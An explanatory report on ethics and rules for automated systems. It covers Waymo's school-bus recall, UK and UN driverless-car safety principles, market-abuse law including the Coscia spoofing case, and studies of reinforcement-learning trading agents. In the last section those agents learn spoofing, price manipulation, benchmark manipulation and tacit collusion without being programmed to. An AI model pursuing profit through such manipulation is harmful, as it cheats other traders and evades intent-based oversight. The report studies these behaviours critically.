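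Few cyclists would agree with that ranking, which probably results partly from how the formula measures their safety. With the thresholds from the first paper, a car passing 1 metre away gets a distance score of 0.25, and one passing 2 metres away gets 0.30, so an extra metre of room adds little to the score. A car that has followed 7 metres behind for 15 seconds scores only 0.11, which means the formula treats following at that distance as worse for the cyclist than a brief pass at 1 metre.

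Suryana and colleagues also include a "balance function" to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It lowers the total score when the weights are unequal, and makes it zero if one person's weight is zero. But for a given set of weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it cannot change which path scores highest. Designers can use it to spot unequal weights, but it doesn't protect a cyclist once those weights are set. Suryana and colleagues say that the framework does not endorse breaking the law, and that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance as all or nothing.

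### A rule with no discretion

Cars should treat some traffic rules as absolute. When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, drivers must stop and wait. On an undivided road in Texas, this applies in both directions. Drivers must wait even if they see no children, because a child may be out of sight behind the bus.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken the rule against passing a stopped school bus. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm.

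Waymo agreed to a recall that December and explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Waymo's software includes features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, a Waymo update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In Waymo's words, the system then "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle".

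The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, a lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote on 20 November that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses five times since the company's letter of 5 November. Some of these cars may not yet have received the correction. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance, and Waymo refused. School Transportation News reported that the district had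 counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one that occurred two days before its latest statement.

### The remote worker's answer

That violation, on 12 January 2026, involved a human decision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a wide, undivided street and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

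Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, one of them following the Waymo car. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the worker gave the wrong answer.

### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the correction. In one case that Austin's school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

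A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. The correction clearly did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate whether the correction helped. Installation ended only eight weeks after the first known case, and the query came almost a year later, so most of the incidents could fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped considerably.

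Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that Waymo promised to answer the regulator's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of violations would be, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires someone to record the car and report it.

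### Ethics, rule-following or perception

The fault behind the recall was mainly a failure of rule-following. The cars had detected the school buses, since they slowed or stopped for them. A mistaken prediction then created a conflict between the school bus rule and the rule against obstructing priority vehicles, and the cars broke the first by wrongly giving priority to the second. A rulebook that ranked the school bus rule near the top would have kept the cars still despite the mistaken prediction.

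The January case looks more like a failure of perception. The car's software was uncertain about the scene, and the worker made the decisive mistake by giving it a wrong answer. Waymo's design contributed too, because that single answer was enough to send the car past the bus. The company could have programmed its cars to stay stopped whenever either the software or the worker indicated that the signals might be on, which would delay a car by a few seconds if the lights were off.

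Neither explanation suggests that a car weighed the danger to children and decided to accept it. Waymo used the word "reasoned" to describe a calculation about obstruction, not a moral judgement. The causes of the other incidents after November 2025 are not public, so different kinds of fault may be involved.

Waymo's managers, not its cars, made the ethical decision in this case. They kept the cars running during school hours against the district's wishes, knowing that their correction might be incomplete. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. That record is a serious argument for keeping the cars on the road in general, but a poor one for keeping them near school buses when children are boarding, since Waymo could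 have suspended part of the service and kept most of the benefit.

The case also counts against giving cars the same discretion with every rule. A school bus can easily stop for more than 12 seconds. If Suryana and colleagues' supervisor treated the bus like the cyclist, the passenger's score would fall below 0.7 and the planner would start planning a way past. Their method would need a list of rules that a low passenger score can never override. A hard constraint works badly behind a parked van but suits the school bus, because waiting there is nearly always safe and the rule protects children the car may be unable to see.

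### Britain's careful and competent driver

Regulators are now writing standards for how driverless cars should behave. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, to which the transport secretary must pay particular attention when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall.

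The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought even this standard was too low for machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that inventing one could delay cars that would save lives.

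The draft has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the *Highway Code*;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
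9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The government can still change these proposals after the consultation. They would guide the transport secretary's decision to authorise a vehicle, and the company responsible for the vehicle would have to make sure it complied.

The sixth principle includes avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. A fleet that reduced total injuries by passing cyclists too closely, as in the earlier overtaking example, would have trouble meeting this principle.

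The British government chose to assess how driverless cars behave rather than set a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large driverless fleets yet, so there is too little data to check whether cars meet such a target, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

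The school bus case supports this choice. The consultation paper cites Waymo's research, which found an 85 percent reduction in serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. A company's cars could meet a demanding crash target while still passing stopped school buses, as long as they hit nobody, but an examiner checking the first principle would fail them.

None of the ten principles requires explicit ethical reasoning. A car could satisfy them with hard constraints, weighted costs or a neural network, as long as it drove well. The principles also do not require a car to explain its actions, because the government chose to leave explainability to other parts of the regulations.

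The principles have no order of priority either, although they can conflict. For example, a car that strictly obeyed a no-crossing rule and waited behind the parked van could create new dangers as other drivers tried to get past. British law already has an exception for that case, but it won't have one for every case. The third principle calls for "contextually appropriate action" against hazards, and engineers struggle to program phrases like that. They will need their own method for resolving conflicts between the principles.

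### The UN regulation

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which sets vehicle standards that many countries share, has developed a regulation on automated driving systems. The regulation was still a draft when Britain published its consultation in June 2026, and the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. Its general standard, which is almost identical to Britain's, is that these systems be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The British government cited this similarity as a reason not to require a higher level of safety, since companies could then build to one standard for several countries.

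The UN draft also requires manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, evaluate their own simulations and tests, and monitor and report on their vehicles once they are in use. They must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

The manufacturer's engineers must explain why the car's behaviour is acceptable, but the car itself does not have to give reasons. A planner with explicit norms might make the safety case easier to write, because engineers could point to the rule that governs each conflict. With a neural network, they would have to rely much more on tests.

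Testing cars before approval isn't enough, because their software keeps changing. Waymo's cars had features for making way for priority vehicles before August 2025, but Waymo says those features caused this fault only after the update. An examiner who tested them in July could have passed the cars.

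## Market conduct rules and the problem of intent

Market rules can be harder to apply than traffic rules because a violation can depend on intent. A video is enough to show that a car drove past a stopped school bus, whatever its software was calculating. But two traders may send identical orders and only one of them break the law, because of what each planned to do next. This makes it hard for engineers to write such rules into a trading agent and for regulators to tell afterwards whether the agent followed them.

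### What the rules protect

Most market rules protect honest prices, fair access or orderly trading. Traders treat the order book as evidence of how much other people want to buy or sell, so false orders can lead them to trade at a worse price. A single abusive program can also harm honest firms by reducing confidence in every firm that trades in a similar way, according to *Market Watch* (2013), a newsletter from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

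Fair access means an exchange handles everyone's orders under the same rules. A trader who deliberately clogs the exchange's systems deprives other traders of fair access.

Orderly trading is a vaguer term. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, listed some signs of it in its guidance to traders, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). These include a rational relationship between one price and the next, and a close link between price changes and the volume of trades. Orderly trading matters most in the closing period, when the exchange sets the settlement price that determines what traders owe each other.

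### Offences and their lawful lookalikes

Manipulation is the broadest offence. According to Wellman, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, defines it as intentional conduct designed to deceive investors by controlling or artificially affecting the market. Most of the narrower offences resemble things honest traders do every day.

| Conduct | What the trader does | Lawful conduct that looks similar |
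|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Places orders, intending to cancel them before anyone fills them | A market maker cancels old quotes because the price has moved |
| Layering | Spoofs with several orders at different prices on one side of the book, to get a trade on the other side | A seller spreads a large, genuine order over several prices |
| Wash trading | Trades with itself on purpose, to fake activity | Two orders from the same account meet by accident |
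| Quote stuffing | Floods the exchange with orders and cancellations to slow rivals down | A market maker updates hundreds of quotes during a sharp price move |
| Banging the close | Trades heavily in the closing period to move the settlement price | A fund that has promised its investors the closing price trades at the close |

The boundaries between these offences are loose. The EU's markets regulator uses a single definition for layering and spoofing, and the CFTC counts overloading an exchange's quotation system as a form of spoofing. Nandi and colleagues call any trade in which one account is both buyer and seller a self-match. Software can detect a self-match with certainty, but it cannot determine whether the trader intended it. Nandi and colleagues say that all their simulator's alerts recognise patterns and do not estimate intent.

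A market maker has to cancel old quotes quickly when news arrives, to avoid trading at a bad price. Its program may cancel thousands of orders a day, even though the market maker intended to trade on every one of them when it was placed.

### The Coscia trades

In 2011, Michael Coscia, an experienced American trader, used a program he had designed to trade oil futures on ICE Futures Europe, a London exchange. Oil futures are contracts to buy or sell oil at a fixed price on a later date. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), which announced his penalty, records a 609-millisecond cycle that Wellman later used in his slides. The program started a cycle only when the price had been steady for a while, the spread was wide enough, and the best orders on each side were within a certain size range.

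| Time (milliseconds) | What the program did | Best bid | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Placed an order to buy 17 lots at $115.86 | 115.86 | 115.88 |
| 23 | Placed an order to sell 122 lots at $115.89 | 115.87 | 115.88 |
| 122 | Placed an order to sell 85 lots at $115.88 | 115.86 | 115.88 |
| 231 | Placed an order to sell 54 lots at $115.87 | 115.86 | 115.88 |
| 232–234 | Bought 17 lots at $115.86 | | |
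| 257–265 | Cancelled all three sell orders | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 294 | Placed an order to sell 17 lots at $115.88 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 316 | Placed an order to buy 99 lots at $115.82 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 423 | Placed an order to buy 88 lots at $115.83 | 115.84 | 115.86 |
| 550 | Placed an order to buy 122 lots at $115.86 | 115.85 | 115.88 |
| 579 | Sold 17 lots at $115.88 | | |
| 593–609 | Cancelled all three buy orders | 115.87 | 115.90 |

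At the start, anyone who wanted to buy immediately had to pay $115.88. Coscia wanted to pay $115.86, so he needed a seller to lower their price. His three large orders made it look as if 261 lots were for sale. If the book had otherwise held 40 lots on each side, these orders would have changed its imbalance from 0 to about −0.77, a strong signal that the price was about to fall. Other traders responded by selling to him at $115.86. He then did the reverse, using 309 lots of buy orders to find someone who would pay $115.88.

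The profit was two cents a barrel on 17,000 barrels, or $340. The program often repeated the pattern hundreds of times a day. Over six weeks, Coscia made a net profit of $279,920 on this exchange, although he lost money on one of the three products he traded.

Most of those who lost money to Coscia were running trading programs themselves. The FCA found no significant effect on the price of oil, but his orders typically made up about three quarters of those near the best prices, and at least one major trader left the exchange because of him. Witnesses at his later US trial described losses ranging from $480 in 400 milliseconds to one firm's estimate of "low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

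### Why the orders alone prove little

Another trader might send exactly the same orders as Coscia for the first 231 milliseconds because she really wants to sell 261 lots and, as a market maker, is also happy to buy 17 at a slightly lower price. If the price of American crude jumps just after she buys them, her sell orders are too cheap, so her program cancels all three. The exchange's record of her orders up to that point would match Coscia's line for line, yet she would have done nothing wrong.

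Coscia, by contrast, had good reason to hope that nobody would accept his large orders. If someone had bought all 261 lots, he would have sold about $30 million of oil, most of which he didn't have, and each one-cent rise in the price would have cost him $2,610. A sensible trader wouldn't take that risk to make $340, and Coscia's program was designed to avoid it. If anyone filled part of a large order, the program cancelled the rest of the large orders, but it let a partly filled small order stand. In Brent, 44.5 percent of his small orders and 0.1 percent of his large ones traded in full.

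A US jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. On appeal, he argued that the spoofing law was too vague. He said that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs.

The appeals court disagreed. Writing for the court in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) held that spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order at the moment the trader places it. He contrasted this with a fill-or-kill order, which the trader wants filled but the exchange cancels unless it can fill the whole order at once. In his account, lawful orders are cancelled only because of something that happens after they are placed.

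That last distinction is weaker than it looks, because Coscia's program also cancelled in response to later events. It cancelled the large orders when a few hundred milliseconds had passed, the small order had traded, or someone had begun to fill a large one. Together, these conditions left a large order almost no chance to trade, which revealed his intent. A better test is whether the trader would still have placed the order if someone were certain to accept it at once. The imaginary market maker would have placed it, but Coscia would not. Engineers could build a rough version of this test into a trading agent by making the agent ignore any profit that an order would earn only through its effect on other traders.

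A court has to determine intent from evidence. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the software for Coscia, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. When officials asked why the program cancelled large orders that were about to trade, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The trading records showed that 0.57 percent of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times as big as his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

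Ripple accepted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but thought a jury could easily infer it from the evidence as a whole. Park's testimony explained what the large orders were for, which the statistics, though persuasive, could not do. If a program arrives at the same pattern by trial and error, no witness can explain the orders' purpose in this way.

### How much intent each rule requires

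Congress banned spoofing and two other disruptive practices in US futures markets in 2010. The three bans differ in how much prosecutors or regulators have to prove about the trader's state of mind, as do other market conduct rules.

| Rule | What it prohibits | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on violating bids and offers | Paying more than the lowest offer, or selling for less than the highest bid | Irrelevant |
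| US closing-period ban | Disrupting trading while the exchange sets the settlement price | At least reckless |
| US spoofing ban | Placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades | Intentional |
| UK market abuse law in 2011 | Orders likely to give a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price | Not part of the basic test, but legitimate reasons can be a defence |
| ICE's disorderly trading rule | High or low ticking, aggressive bidding "or otherwise" | Not mentioned |

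The ban on violating bids and offers is the rule best suited to a machine, because a program can check compliance by comparing two prices. The ban does not apply where the exchange's matching software makes a violation impossible.

The closing-period ban requires judgement. The CFTC advised traders to assess market conditions, and how their orders might affect them, before placing a bid or offer. CME Group, which runs large US futures exchanges, had already objected that nobody could do this before every order in a market that moves in milliseconds. That is true of people, so the firm has to build the assessment into the program or restrict what the program may do near the close.

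The CFTC says that recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing. But a single order can break the law, even if it is partly filled or fails to move the price. The Futures Industry Association, a trade body, complained that lawful trading would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct unless regulators also had to prove an intent to manipulate. It gave the example of a trader who orders more than she needs, to be sure of getting enough, and plans from the start to cancel the excess.

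The CFTC refused to add the extra requirement because Congress had not included it. It addressed the example by exempting cancellations that are part of a legitimate, good-faith attempt to trade. This protects the trader who over-orders, since she does want to buy. But deciding what counts as "good faith" requires much of the judgement that the short definition seemed to avoid, and an engineer can't turn it into a number any more easily than "contextually appropriate action" on the road.

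Under British law, the starting point was the impression that the orders gave. But the FCA could not fine someone who had taken all reasonable precautions, and it treated deliberate abuse as more serious when setting penalties. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied a similar test since 2016, and Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The FCA concluded its first case under the regulation's main offences in December 2020. It fined Corrado Abbattista, a fund's chief investment officer, £100,000 for manipulating the market with large orders and banned him from regulated work, as the law firm Debevoise (2021) reported.

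### Rules for firms, and a voluntary code

Other rules apply to the firm and its systems regardless of intent. Lodhi, in *High Frequency Trading (2)*, writes that the EU requires high-frequency traders to be authorised, to keep time-stamped records of their algorithms for five years, and to have controls that stop faulty orders and disorderly trading. The records help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but the rules don't specify how it should treat other traders.

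Exchanges and brokers add their own conditions, so one scheme can break several sets of rules at once. The FCA, the CFTC and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange each fined Coscia, and Energy Voice puts the fines at about $903,000, $1.4 million and $800,000 respectively. ICE had found his trading pattern with a monitoring tool. Coscia was not a member of ICE and reached it through a broker's connection, which is one reason regulators also expect brokers to screen their customers' orders.

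Much currency trading takes place outside exchanges, where such rules have less reach. Central banks and private firms therefore wrote the FX Global Code, a set of principles that firms can publicly commit to but that has no legal force. Under the code, firms should not place orders or quote prices with the intent of disrupting the market. The code also covers "last look", in which a dealer who has quoted a price can still reject the customer's trade. A dealer may use that moment to check the price, but not to gather information from customers whose trades it never meant to accept. Here too, the same rejection can be proper or improper depending on the dealer's reason for it.

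### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

*CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes two procedural changes the CFTC made in 2025, neither of which alters what counts as spoofing. The agency issued an advisory under which only material compliance violations go to the enforcement division, and it extended the time people have to respond before it brings charges from 14 days to 30.

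Spoofing remains a priority for the CFTC. In March 2026, its enforcement director listed it as one, along with wash trading and disruptive trading in the closing period, according to Clifford Chance's *CFTC Enforcement Director Outlines Enforcement Priorities, Addresses Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026). In May, the CFTC found that Sidney Lebental had spoofed about 50 times, mostly in futures on long-term US government bonds, and its order repeated the 2010 law's definition of spoofing. Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading for a month, without admitting or denying the findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

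The spoofing ban covers futures, so US authorities pursue similar conduct in shares under older laws against fraud and manipulation. In June 2026, the fund manager Mingran Wang pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a case involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), he allegedly placed the false orders through one broker and the genuine ones through another, often in his wife's name. He chose thinly traded securities, in which a few orders can move the price.

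Investigators also reported finding notes on his computer. One read that the "most important thing is to hide", and others contained advice to randomise the pattern and plans for a cover story. Like Park's testimony, the notes recorded a person's plan in words. They also show why relying on trading patterns is weak, since a spoofer who knows which patterns regulators look for can avoid them.

### Separate professional codes

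Building a trading agent takes traders, engineers and analysts, who answer to different professional codes. Traders follow market law and exchange rulebooks. Software engineers may belong to the Association for Computing Machinery or the IEEE, which have their own ethics codes, and many financial analysts follow the code of the CFA Institute. In 2012, the codes of three associations for financial engineers and risk managers did not discuss the ethics of automation.

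Problems can pass unnoticed between these groups. An engineer may check that a program cancels its orders on time without knowing that the cancellations are illegal. An analyst may legitimately find that large orders on one side of the book make trades on the other side more likely. Coscia had noticed the same thing by watching his screen, but he committed fraud when he had someone build a program to exploit it with orders he didn't intend to have filled. A firm that divides this work among three people may have nobody who sees the whole plan.

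The codes also contain little about harm that nobody plans. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, observes that research on the ethics of high-frequency trading has focused on deliberate manipulation. Yet many programs that follow similar strategies can push a market in the same direction even if each behaves properly, and a rule about intent can't prevent that kind of harm.

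### Whether speed is an unfair advantage

Some critics think the authorities are pursuing the wrong people. *US spoofing crackdown is a case of misplaced priorities*, an opinion article on Risk.net, argues that high-frequency trading includes worse practices than spoofing, although only spoofers go to prison. Critics often complain about races like the one across New Jersey, in which fast traders get ahead of the rest of a split order. These traders use public information and genuine orders and may break no rule, but the investor who split the order can pay more as a result.

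Lodhi sets out both sides of the argument over whether trading on speed resembles insider trading. Insider trading is illegal because some people can act on information before others have it, and a trader who is a thousandth of a second ahead has a similar advantage. The usual reply is that an insider has information nobody else can get, whereas anyone may buy a faster connection. On this view, profiting from speed is no different from profiting from better analysis, and the rest of the market benefits because prices become accurate sooner and spreads narrow. *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* takes the favourable side, arguing that automated markets are already largely becoming more effective and that society should benefit.

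The defence that anyone may buy faster trading is weak when only a few firms can afford it. For most investors, though, the more important question is whether competition over speed raises or lowers their total trading costs, and the figures Lodhi cites don't settle this. In 2010 data on S&P 500 futures, high-frequency traders made an average of $1.92 per contract from large institutions and $3.49 from small investors. In another study, 31 such firms earned more than $29 million in a month. Lodhi thinks slightly narrower spreads for everyone else don't justify gains on this scale for so few firms, and would ban or severely restrict high-frequency trading.

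A contract was worth roughly $55,000 at the time, so $3.49 was less than 0.01% of its value. The smallest price change was $12.50 per contract, so a small investor came out ahead if competition between fast traders improved the price by even one such step. Otherwise, the $3.49 was a pure loss. Profit figures alone don't show which happened, because market makers also earn a profit when they provide a useful service. The numbers are also 16 years old, and the firms, their equipment and their competitors have changed.

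Wellman instead objects to the race for speed itself, whoever wins it. When an exchange matches orders continuously, even the smallest speed advantage matters, so firms keep paying to be a few microseconds faster than each other. The economy gains nothing when a price adjusts in 190 microseconds rather than 200. His proposal to match orders once a second would remove most of the reward for this spending without treating fast traders as cheats. Investors would wait up to a second for a trade, a delay few of them would notice.

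This is a more convincing case for reform than the comparison with insider trading, and it places the responsibility with exchanges and regulators. An ethically designed trading agent could not solve the problem by trading slowly. If it were a market maker, it would soon lose its money to faster traders.

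## Trading agents that learn to manipulate markets, and attempts to prevent it

Coscia devised his scheme himself and paid someone to program it, but a program that learns by trial and error can find such a scheme without anyone suggesting it. This can happen when the program is rewarded for profit and trains in a market where misleading other traders is profitable. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only in simulated markets, some of which make manipulation easier than it would be on a real exchange.

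### Q-learning

Many of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every state it can be in, such as "holding shares, price above target", and a column for every action it can take. Each cell contains a Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state. After every step the program updates one cell:

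new Q = (1 − w) × old Q + w × (reward + g × best Q in the next state)

The number *w* sets how much weight new experience gets, and *g*, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a cell contains 2, *w* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.9. The program takes the action, earns 1, and arrives in a state whose best Q-value is 3. The new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.7), or 2.17.

The last term credits an action for rewards that come later. Placing an order that never trades earns nothing itself, but its Q-value rises if it tends to lead to a state in which the program can sell at a good price. Goldstein adds that the program usually experiments less as its estimates improve. The table records how profitable an action was but not why, so it doesn't distinguish profit from a good forecast from profit from a false order.

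### Spoofing that nobody programmed

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and find out what encourages traders to do it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that the program in a related 2016 model chose from a list of actions its researchers had already defined as honest or manipulative. Such a program can learn when manipulation is profitable, but it doesn't have to discover how to manipulate the market.

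Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave his program no such list. He put a Q-learner into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Ten were fast programs that forecast the next price movement from the order book. Half of the slower traders bid more or less at random, and the other half compared the price with their own estimate of the share's value. The learner could buy at the current price, place a bid slightly below it, refresh or cancel its bids, sell its shares, or do nothing. Each of these actions is lawful by itself. Its reward was the gain or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange.

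With waiting bids of 1,500 shares, the learner made an average of $120,997 a day. A restricted version, which could only buy, sell or do nothing, made $405. Byrd had also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the unrestricted learner an average score of 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a spoofer and 0 for an honest trader, both of which he had written by hand. He concluded that the learner had discovered spoofing by itself.

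With bids of 2,500 shares, the learner made $61,764 a day, while the ten fast programs together lost about $7 million. Nearly all of that money went to the slower traders, presumably because the fast programs could no longer exploit them. A firm that looked only at its own accounts would therefore have badly underestimated its program's effect. The learner also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when another trader filled its waiting bids.

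### Buying slowly and selling quickly

Manipulation doesn't always require false orders. Every trade moves the price a little, and a trader who buys and then sells the same quantity can sometimes profit from those movements alone. Tsaknaki and colleagues studied this with a standard model in which a trade has two effects. It changes the market price for good, and it also makes that one trade more expensive. If the trader buys *v* units in one step:

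lasting rise in price = θ × v^δ

extra cost per unit = κ × v

Sales have the same effects in the opposite direction. The exponent δ determines how an order's lasting effect on the price grows with its size. If δ is 1, an order twice as large has twice the lasting effect. Tsaknaki and colleagues set it to 0.1, so doubling the order adds only 7 percent to that effect. Many small purchases then raise the price more than a few large sales lower it.

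Suppose the trader has *T* steps, buys *a* units in each of the first *n*, and sells everything at a constant speed in the rest. The expected gain is:

gain = A × a^(1+δ) − B × a²

where

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) × (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ × [n + n²/(T − n)]

A measures the profit from moving the price and B measures the extra costs. The best buying speed is:

a = [(1 + δ) × A / (2 × B)]^(1/(1 − δ))

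Tsaknaki and colleagues use 21 steps, with θ at 0.0001 and κ at 0.0003. If the trader buys for 14 steps and sells for 7, A is 0.0060 and B is 0.0126, and the best plan is to buy about 0.226 units per step and sell about 0.451. The purchases raise the price by a total of 0.00121, while the sales lower it by only 0.00065. Relative to the starting price, the trader buys at an average of 0.000628 higher, including the extra cost, and sells at an average of 0.000794 higher. The trader therefore gains about 0.0005 on 3.16 units.

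Buying for 18 steps and selling for 3 is the best of these two-speed plans, with a gain of about 0.0010. These amounts are tiny, but the trader can earn them without any information about what the asset is worth. If δ were 1, any plan that ended with no holdings would lose money at these values of θ and κ.

A real trader doesn't know θ, κ or δ, so Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding a profitable plan from limited data. A model-based method was given the correct formulas and estimated the three numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. A reinforcement-learning program wasn't given the formulas and trained on 500 simulated trading sessions. It used neural networks instead of a lookup table because it could choose any quantity. The table shows the average gain in new sessions at three levels of volatility (random price movement).

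| Volatility | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders | Learning program, 500 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0020) | −0.1071 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| Medium (0.0030) | −0.2562 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| High (0.0168) | −0.5942 | −0.4082 | 0.0011, within the range of chance |

At medium volatility, the learning program beat the model-based method even when that method had ten times as much data. At low volatility, 5,000 orders were enough to estimate the three numbers well, and the model-based method did better. At high volatility, both methods failed, and even a trader who knew the true values could not make a profit distinguishable from noise in 1,000 test sessions. Tsaknaki and colleagues based this high level on real data for Microsoft shares.

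The experiment is weaker evidence about profit-seeking than it seems, because the reward printed in the paper isn't profit. It adds the price times the quantity bought, although buying reduces a trader's cash. The best action in any single step is therefore to buy, and the rules force the program to sell whatever it holds at the end. The program learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. When the researchers reversed the sign of that part of the reward, it went in the opposite direction. The original plan's average gain of 0.0005 matches the best that the formula allows for 20 purchases and one sale, so the plan works, but the reward had pushed the program towards it. Byrd's learner, which was rewarded for actual trading gains, is better evidence that the pursuit of profit can lead to misconduct.

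A trading program can also profit outside the market it manipulates. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) describes an experiment in which a learning program held contracts whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from recent trades. The program traded at a loss to move the benchmark, and gained more on the contracts than it lost. That gain came from the people on the other side of the contracts, who may never trade in the manipulated market. A pre-trade gate with data from only that market could not detect what the program stood to gain.

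### Programs that hold back from competing

Learning programs can also harm a market by trading too little. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $10 is worth $11. If both buy heavily, the price soon approaches $11 and neither earns much. Each would earn more if both bought a little at a time, because the price would rise slowly. But either could do even better by buying heavily while the other holds back, so restraint is hard to sustain without an agreement.

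Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs could sustain collusion. In their simulated market, the programs replaced the speculators who have information about an asset's value. The other participants were a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, and long-term investors who don't respond to such information. Dou and colleagues compared the programs' profits with those of fully competitive speculators and those of a perfect cartel. Goldstein reports that profits were well above the competitive level when random trading was light or heavy, but not in between.

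When random trading is light, the programs learn what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They all trade cautiously as long as the price stays within a certain range. If one of them trades heavily enough to push the price out of that range, the others start trading heavily too, and everyone's profits fall. Because this happens during training, the Q-value of being the first to trade heavily ends up low. The strategy works only in a fairly quiet market, where an unusual price is a reliable sign that one of the programs has traded heavily.

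When random trading is heavy, the programs earn more without any such threat, because they all become too cautious over time. A program that tries an aggressive trade may lose a lot through bad luck, which lowers that action's Q-value. It then seldom tries the action again, so its estimate stays too low. It does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps choosing those actions. Goldstein calls the threat-based mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

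Slides by Ji sort markets into four types by how efficient they are and how unequally information is distributed in them. The price-trigger mechanism appears in only one type, and biased learning produces the collusion in the other three.

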